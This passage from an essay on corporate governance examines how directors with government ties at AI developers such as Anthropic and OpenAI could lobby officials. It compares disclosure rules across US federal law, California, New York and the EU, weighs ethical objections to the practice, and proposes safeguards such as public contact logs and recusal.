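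OpenAI's lobbying reports would probably not include anything he says as a government adviser, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts public officials acting in their official capacity and people taking part in formal federal advisory committees. The exemption makes sense, since he is supposed to be working for the public in that role, but it leaves his recusals as the main protection against his using the role to help OpenAI.

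### The same phone call in California, New York and Brussels

The federal Act does not cover lobbying of state governments, so it would not apply if the director instead made two half-hour calls in one month to a California state senator's chief of staff about an amendment to SB 53.

Under the rules implementing California's Political Reform Act, an employee usually becomes a lobbyist if they spend at least a third of their paid time in a calendar month communicating directly with state officials to influence them. Preparation does not count towards that third. If the director works about 13 hours a month for the company, an hour of calls is less than 8% of that time, so she would not be a lobbyist under this test.

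California uses a different test for outside lobbyists, who qualify if they earn $2,000 or more in a month for direct communication with officials. At $80,000 for 40 hours, the director's time costs $2,000 an hour, so one hour of such communication in a month would meet the threshold. Her duty to register could therefore depend on whether the state treated her as an employee or an outside contractor. The company may have to report her costs either way, since businesses that employ lobbyists in California file quarterly reports.

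New York requires an organisation to register if it expects to spend more than $5,000 a year on lobbying, regardless of the percentage of time anyone spends on it. The state counts as a lobbyist anyone whom a client retains, employs or "designates" to lobby, so a director who phones a legislator's office once at the company's request could qualify. Lobbying reports are due every two months and must identify the person or body contacted. The director's call would therefore be more likely to appear in New York's public records than in federal ones.

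The European Union's Transparency Register lists organisations rather than individual lobbyists. It covers activities meant to influence EU laws and policies, however little of a person's time they take, so a call to the office of a member of the European Parliament would count. Companies estimate their annual lobbying costs and list the EU proposals they are trying to influence. They must register before doing certain things, such as meeting a European commissioner.

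Members of the European Parliament and senior Commission officials must also publish many of their scheduled meetings with lobbyists. Those records can include the date, the topic and the official involved, details that US federal reports don't give for individual meetings. But the European records might not include unscheduled phone calls, which is probably how a director would contact a close friend in office.

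### What a listed company must disclose about directors

US securities rules require companies with publicly traded shares to tell investors about their directors. Anthropic must disclose each director's recent jobs, other public company boards, pay and committee memberships, and explain which experience or skills made the person suitable for the board. It must also report significant business dealings with its directors and name any director who attended fewer than 75% of board and committee meetings.

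When a listed company appoints a new director between shareholder meetings, it must normally announce the appointment within four business days. The announcement must describe any arrangement under which someone else selected the director. This should make it easier to learn who chose Anthropic's future directors than who chose Liddell, who was appointed before the company was listed.

These rules do not require a company to list a director's conversations with officials. Anthropic could say that it values a director's government experience without saying whether the director will use it to lobby. If a director's phone call helped lift an export ban, the company might have to tell investors that the ban had ended, because this could affect the share price, but it would not usually have to mention the call. Federal law also does not generally require listed companies to tell shareholders what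 they spend on politics, though many do voluntarily.

Journalists can sometimes fill these gaps by using the Freedom of Information Act to request emails and calendars from agencies such as the Commerce Department. The act does not cover Congress or the president's closest advisers, the people a politically connected director is most likely to know.

Nasdaq's test for an independent director covers ties to the company, such as recent employment, large payments and family relationships with executives, but not ties to government. A former White House official who still speaks to the president every week could qualify as independent.

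Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to make up a majority of the board, set executives' pay and oversee the choice of new directors. Controlled companies, in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors, are exempt from all three requirements. Their audit committees must still consist of independent directors.

Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, as KSL reported. Five of its seven directors are not executives, so it may not need the exemption for the board as a whole. However, Nasdaq's test also considers directors' other ties to the company.

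Daniela Amodei is responsible for government relations, so she may have good reason to prefer board candidates with political connections. Anthropic must tell investors that it relies on the exemption, but it does not have to publish the committee's discussions of a candidate's contacts.

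## Ethical objections, replies and safeguards

A director can obey all these laws and still act wrongly. Four objections to using well-connected directors as lobbyists concern unequal access, secrecy, weak oversight and the private use of public office. All four can apply even if the company sincerely wants better regulation.

### Unequal access

The first objection is about who gets a hearing:

1. Officials don't have time to hear everyone who wants to influence a decision.
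2. They tend to answer a former colleague before a stranger.
3. A person's chance of a hearing should not depend on friendships with officials.
4. Therefore, a company that reaches officials through a director's friendships has an unfair advantage.

Suppose a senator's aide has time for 20 meetings a week and receives 200 requests. If ten requests come from former colleagues and she accepts them all, she can accept only ten of the other 190, or about 5%. A hospital administrator who fears AI-assisted cyberattacks may have as much to tell her as an AI company's director does, but he will probably not get a meeting.

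The best reply is that officials need expertise. Someone drafting an incident-reporting rule has to know how long engineers take to work out why a model misbehaved, and developers know this better than anyone. The aide may also know from experience whether she can trust her former colleague. But the need for expertise mostly justifies listening to the company, and an engineer the aide has never met could give her the same facts.

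Supporters of regulation can add that their opponents lobby too. According to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026), Anthropic defended its first donation to Public First Action by saying that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose these efforts". It gave the group another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). Its total of $40 million is less than a third of what Leading the Future said it raised in 2025. If developers that want safety rules stopped using their contacts, officials might hear mainly from opponents of regulation. That is a fair reason for one well-funded group to answer another, but it doesn't give people without contacts, such as the hospital administrator, access to officials.

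### Hidden influence

The second objection would apply even if everyone had equal access:

1. To judge advice, people need to know who gave it and what that person stood to gain.
2. The public usually cannot find out that a director advised an official in private.
3. So the public cannot weigh the advice, and people who disagree cannot answer it.
4. Advice that shapes a law should be open to both.

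A defender can argue that the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government for help or a change in policy, and that directors have this right like everyone else. Privacy can also make a conversation more honest. A company might tell a senator's office about a gap in its safety tests, but not if attackers could read about it the next day. And the official knows who is calling and can take the caller's interests into account.

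The right to petition does not include a right to lobby secretly for pay. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required people paid to lobby Congress to register and report who was paying them. The official's knowledge doesn't help the public much, because people outside the conversation can read the final bill but can't see which amendments the director talked the senator out of. The reply justifies keeping a security weakness confidential, but not concealing that the call took place.

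Supporters of safety rules are open to the same criticism, which Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* makes of political action committees (PACs) on their side. Some campaign groups pass money to PACs through nonprofits that generally don't have to publicly name their donors. Anthropic announced its gifts to Public First Action, so voters can take them into account, but they can't do this for gifts from anonymous donors.

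### Promoting the safety record and judging it

The third objection concerns a director who helps supervise safety:

1. A member of a board's safety committee must be willing to conclude that the company's safeguards are inadequate.
2. If she has told officials that the safeguards are good, admitting a failure would embarrass her.
3. People often judge evidence less carefully when one of the possible answers would embarrass them.
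4. She will therefore probably judge the safeguards less well than a director who has not vouched for them.

The best reply is that advocacy could make a board member more careful. A former official who expects to deal with the same senators for years has a strong reason not to vouch for safeguards that might fail. She would also hear officials' concerns and could raise them with the committee. This reply is persuasive until she vouches for the company. After that, the same concern for her reputation gives her a reason to hope that nobody finds a problem.

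Corporate law addresses only part of this conflict. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company's benefit rather than their own. A director who secretly owned part of an auditing firm and voted to hire it would clearly breach this duty. A director who lobbied for the company ordinarily would not, because she would be serving its interests.

In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, the duty also covers serious failures of oversight. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The court found that the shareholder had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A safety committee that meets regularly and reads its reports would be much harder to sue,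 even if one member interprets them too generously, because the duty is aimed mainly at bad faith.

Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its board must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's mission of developing AI responsibly, according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic warns investors that it might delay or abandon business opportunities as a result. For example, its directors could postpone the release of a profitable model because a test suggested that it might help someone make a biological weapon. A director's own standing in Washington is not among the interests the board must balance, so she should give it no weight in that decision.

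The public has little power to enforce this balance. Only shareholders can sue over it, and at a listed company those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $83 offering price that Anthropic (2026) announced in November, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Delaware courts will also generally accept a board's decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a conclusion that a person of sound judgement could approve.

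Someone injured by a dangerous model could sue over the injury, but not over the board's failure to balance the interests, unless they also owned enough shares. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the main ways of holding directors accountable push them to put stockholders' financial interests first. It created the Trust partly to counter that pressure.

The structure of Anthropic's board could produce the conflict, because its safety and risk committee has only two members, Liddell and Narasimhan. There is no public evidence that either man promotes the company's safety record to officials. If one did, and stood aside because of the conflict, the other would have to decide alone.

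When Liddell joined Anthropic's board, the company quoted him as saying that the governance of transformative technologies "matters as much as the technologies themselves". That belief is a good reason to want a seat on a safety committee.

### Private use of public office

The last objection is about where the director's contacts came from:

1. Officials acquire contacts and inside knowledge because the public trusts them with a job.
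2. They should use what they gain from that trust for the public's benefit.
3. A company that pays a former official to lobby is buying the use of those contacts for itself.
4. So a director who lobbies for pay misuses her old office, even if she breaks no law.

The hope of a board seat could also sway officials who have not left yet.

The second premise is too broad. Few people would object to an army surgeon treating private patients after leaving the army, and governments would struggle to recruit good people if leaving meant abandoning everything they had learned there. It makes more sense to object only to some uses of public experience. A director who draws on her knowledge of how a committee schedules its votes is using a skill, but if she asks a favour of an aide whose promotion she approved, she is relying on authority that the public gave her for another purpose.

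She could also reply that a good law justifies her lobbying. If an audit rule prevents a deadly accident, the public benefits from her experience a second time. That is a strong reason if the danger is real and the rule would work. But people who lobby for harmful laws usually believe in them too, so her confidence in the bill can't justify whatever she does to pass it. A better test is whether she would accept the same conduct from a former official promoting a bill she thought was dangerous. She would probably accept a phone call to share accurate information, but would be less likely to accept a request to return a favour.

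### Changing one phone call

Suppose a paid director left the White House 14 months ago and now sits on a developer's safety committee. She privately phones a senator's chief of staff, whom she knows, praises the company's safety record and asks for the senator's support for a bill that the company wants and that would cost it little. All four objections apply to this call. The table shows how they change when only one fact changes.

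| What changes | Unequal access | Hidden influence | Weak oversight | Private use of office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bill would cost the company $500 million a year | Survives | Survives | Survives | Weaker |
| The company publishes the call that day | Survives | Mostly answered | Survives | Survives |
| The director is unpaid | Survives | Survives | Survives, slightly weaker | Weaker |
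| The company opposes the bill | Survives | Survives | Stronger | Survives |

If the bill would cost the company a lot, it is harder to accuse the director of using her old job for private profit. Some suspicion remains, because the company may expect the bill to cost its competitors even more. The chief of staff has still taken her call before a stranger's, and the public doesn't know about the call.

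Publishing the board member's call lets opponents respond before the vote, but only if the notice includes what she asked for. They would learn almost nothing from a notice that she "discussed AI policy". Publication might also make the oversight problem worse, because her praise of the company's safety record would become public.

An unpaid director gains less personally than a paid one, though the company still benefits from her old contacts. She would be about as embarrassed if the safeguards failed. The call would also be harder to trace, because federal lobbying law does not treat an unpaid director as a lobbyist.

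The objections about access and secrecy are equally strong whether the company supports or opposes the bill. Anyone who raises them only against companies that oppose regulation is really objecting to those companies' position.

The oversight objection becomes stronger, however, when a director asks officials to trust her company's safeguards instead of passing a law, because admitting that the safeguards failed would damage her case. A director who wants new rules can admit such a failure, since it helps to show why the rules are necessary.

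### What OpenAI and Anthropic already disclose

The two companies have different policies on political money. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026) states that the company has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and has no employee-funded PAC, and promises transparency if this changes. Employees may donate to campaigns or advise them in a personal capacity. The statement does not mention outside directors.

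It can be hard to tell when someone is acting in a personal capacity. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes a text message from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a group that Leading the Future funds. Leamer wrote that he had four funders and that OpenAI was "just one of them". A spokesperson for Leading the Future denied that it or its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI.

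Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for its president, Greg Brockman, whose donations OpenAI describes as personal. But if someone working on the campaign doesn't separate the company from its president, a senator's aide might not separate a company from its director, even when she says that she speaks only for herself.

Anthropic spends money on politics. In April it formed AnthroPAC, which plans to support candidates from both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily, and federal law caps each person's contributions at $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Anthropic says that Public First Action cannot use either of its $20 million gifts to influence elections, but the group could still spend other donors' money on elections.

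These policies would not tell the public about a director's phone call, because they cover donations rather than conversations.

### Publishing positions and calls

A company that publishes its position on each bill makes its influence less hidden, because reporters and legislators can compare that position with what its representatives say in private. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* supports the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and calls for a federal framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models. Publishing positions has few drawbacks, although a publicly committed company has less room to negotiate.

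A list of laws that a company supports today doesn't show what changes it asked for while they were still bills. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said in an article the group posted that OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken both SB 53 and SB 1047 (Encode AI, 2026). Calvin is not neutral, since he worked on SB 53 and OpenAI subpoenaed him over that work. OpenAI could help settle the dispute by publishing every amendment it requested, with dates, and other developers could do the same.

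A public log of directors' policy contacts would go further. For each contact, it should list the date, the office, the bill and what the director asked for. Entries would have to appear within a few days, because opponents could not respond in time if they were published after the vote. The log could also help a little with unequal access, since a critic who saw that a senator's office had heard from the company could ask for a meeting too.

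Keeping the log would take a few minutes per call, but officials might speak less frankly, and competitors would learn what the company was willing to concede. The company could withhold details of security weaknesses and still list the calls. The first developer to publish a log would also be at a disadvantage, because its opponents could read its requests while keeping their own private. A law that applied to every company would therefore be fairer than a voluntary log.

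Even then, the log would depend on directors reporting their own conversations. A director could easily leave out a remark made at a friend's dinner party about a bill.

### Longer cooling-off periods

A company could ask new directors not to lobby anyone in government, including Congress, for longer than the law requires. This would address the private use of public office, and would reduce unequal access because contacts change jobs and friendships fade. Officials might also be less tempted to favour a company in the hope of a board seat, since they would be less useful to it straight after leaving office.

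Under a three-year rule, the director who left the White House 14 months ago could not phone the senator's office for another 22 months, though she could still advise the company's staff in private. The rule would have made no difference to Liddell, who had been out of government for five years when he joined Anthropic's board. It would have applied to Nakasone for more than two and a half years after he joined OpenAI's.

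The drawback is that officials would lose access to recent expertise. Someone who left an AI testing centre last month may know better than anyone which audit rules would work. The company could allow her to answer officials' written questions, as long as it published the questions and her answers.

### Recusal and separate roles

Recusal is a narrow remedy for the oversight problem. A director who has told officials that the company's tests for biological weapons risks work well would stand aside when the safety committee reviews those tests. The committee would then lose her knowledge of the subject, and recusal would still depend on her recognising the conflict.

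It would be better to keep members of the safety committee out of lobbying altogether. They would not promote the company's safety record or ask officials to support or oppose a bill on the company's behalf. The company would lose credible advocates, but it could send other people.

Anthropic would probably lose very little under this rule. Brown and Cuéllar already deal with the government, and there is no public sign that the company relies on Liddell to do so. Anthropic could also add a third member to the committee, perhaps one of the three non-executive directors who are not on it, so that two would remain if one had to stand aside. At OpenAI, the same rule would apply to Nakasone if he still sits on the safety and security committee.

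The rule should not stop committee members from talking to regulators. If a regulator wants to know whether the board saw a warning about a model, it should be able to privately ask the directors who supervise safety, with no management present. They would be answering questions about the company, not trying to win support for it. A ban on all contact with officials could help a company hide its failures.

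### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders of a listed company can propose that it report more about its lobbying, including directors' contacts with officials. Shareholders then vote on the proposal, usually at the annual meeting. The vote is normally advisory, so the board can ignore it, but a large vote in favour may embarrass directors into agreeing. Preparing the report would take some staff time.

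Under thresholds the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2020, an investor with at least $25,000 of shares must hold them for a year before making a proposal. If those thresholds still apply, someone who bought that much on Anthropic's first day of trading must wait until November 2027.

The founders' 50.1% of the votes also counts on matters put to investors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If four of the seven founders oppose a proposal, it therefore fails even if every public shareholder supports it.

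The founders will keep this power until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company, as Michael Hiltzik wrote in the Los Angeles Times. After that, according to The Standard (2026), directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders will need longer to vote them out.

A proposal that fails can still show what outside investors think. If founders with about half the votes opposed a proposal and it received 30% of all votes, about 60% of the other votes were in favour. Reporters should therefore work out the result without the founders' votes.

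Meta's experience shows the value and limits of such proposals. The Straits Times reports that the company for years resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Adopting the proposals might not have prevented the harm, but the activists had identified a serious risk that the board could have examined earlier.

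Shareholders who oppose safety regulation can also file proposals. They might ask Anthropic to stop lobbying for stricter rules, or to report how much its support for those rules costs investors. The founders' control would protect the company's safety advocacy from these proposals, just as it would protect the company from demands for more disclosure.

Anthropic's trustees may have more influence over lobbying safeguards than its public shareholders. The trustees generally cannot vote on shareholder proposals, but they elect a majority of the board, and four directors would be enough to adopt a public lobbying log or keep safety committee members out of lobbying. OpenAI's investors have no vote on who runs the company, but the Foundation could use its power over board appointments in the same way.
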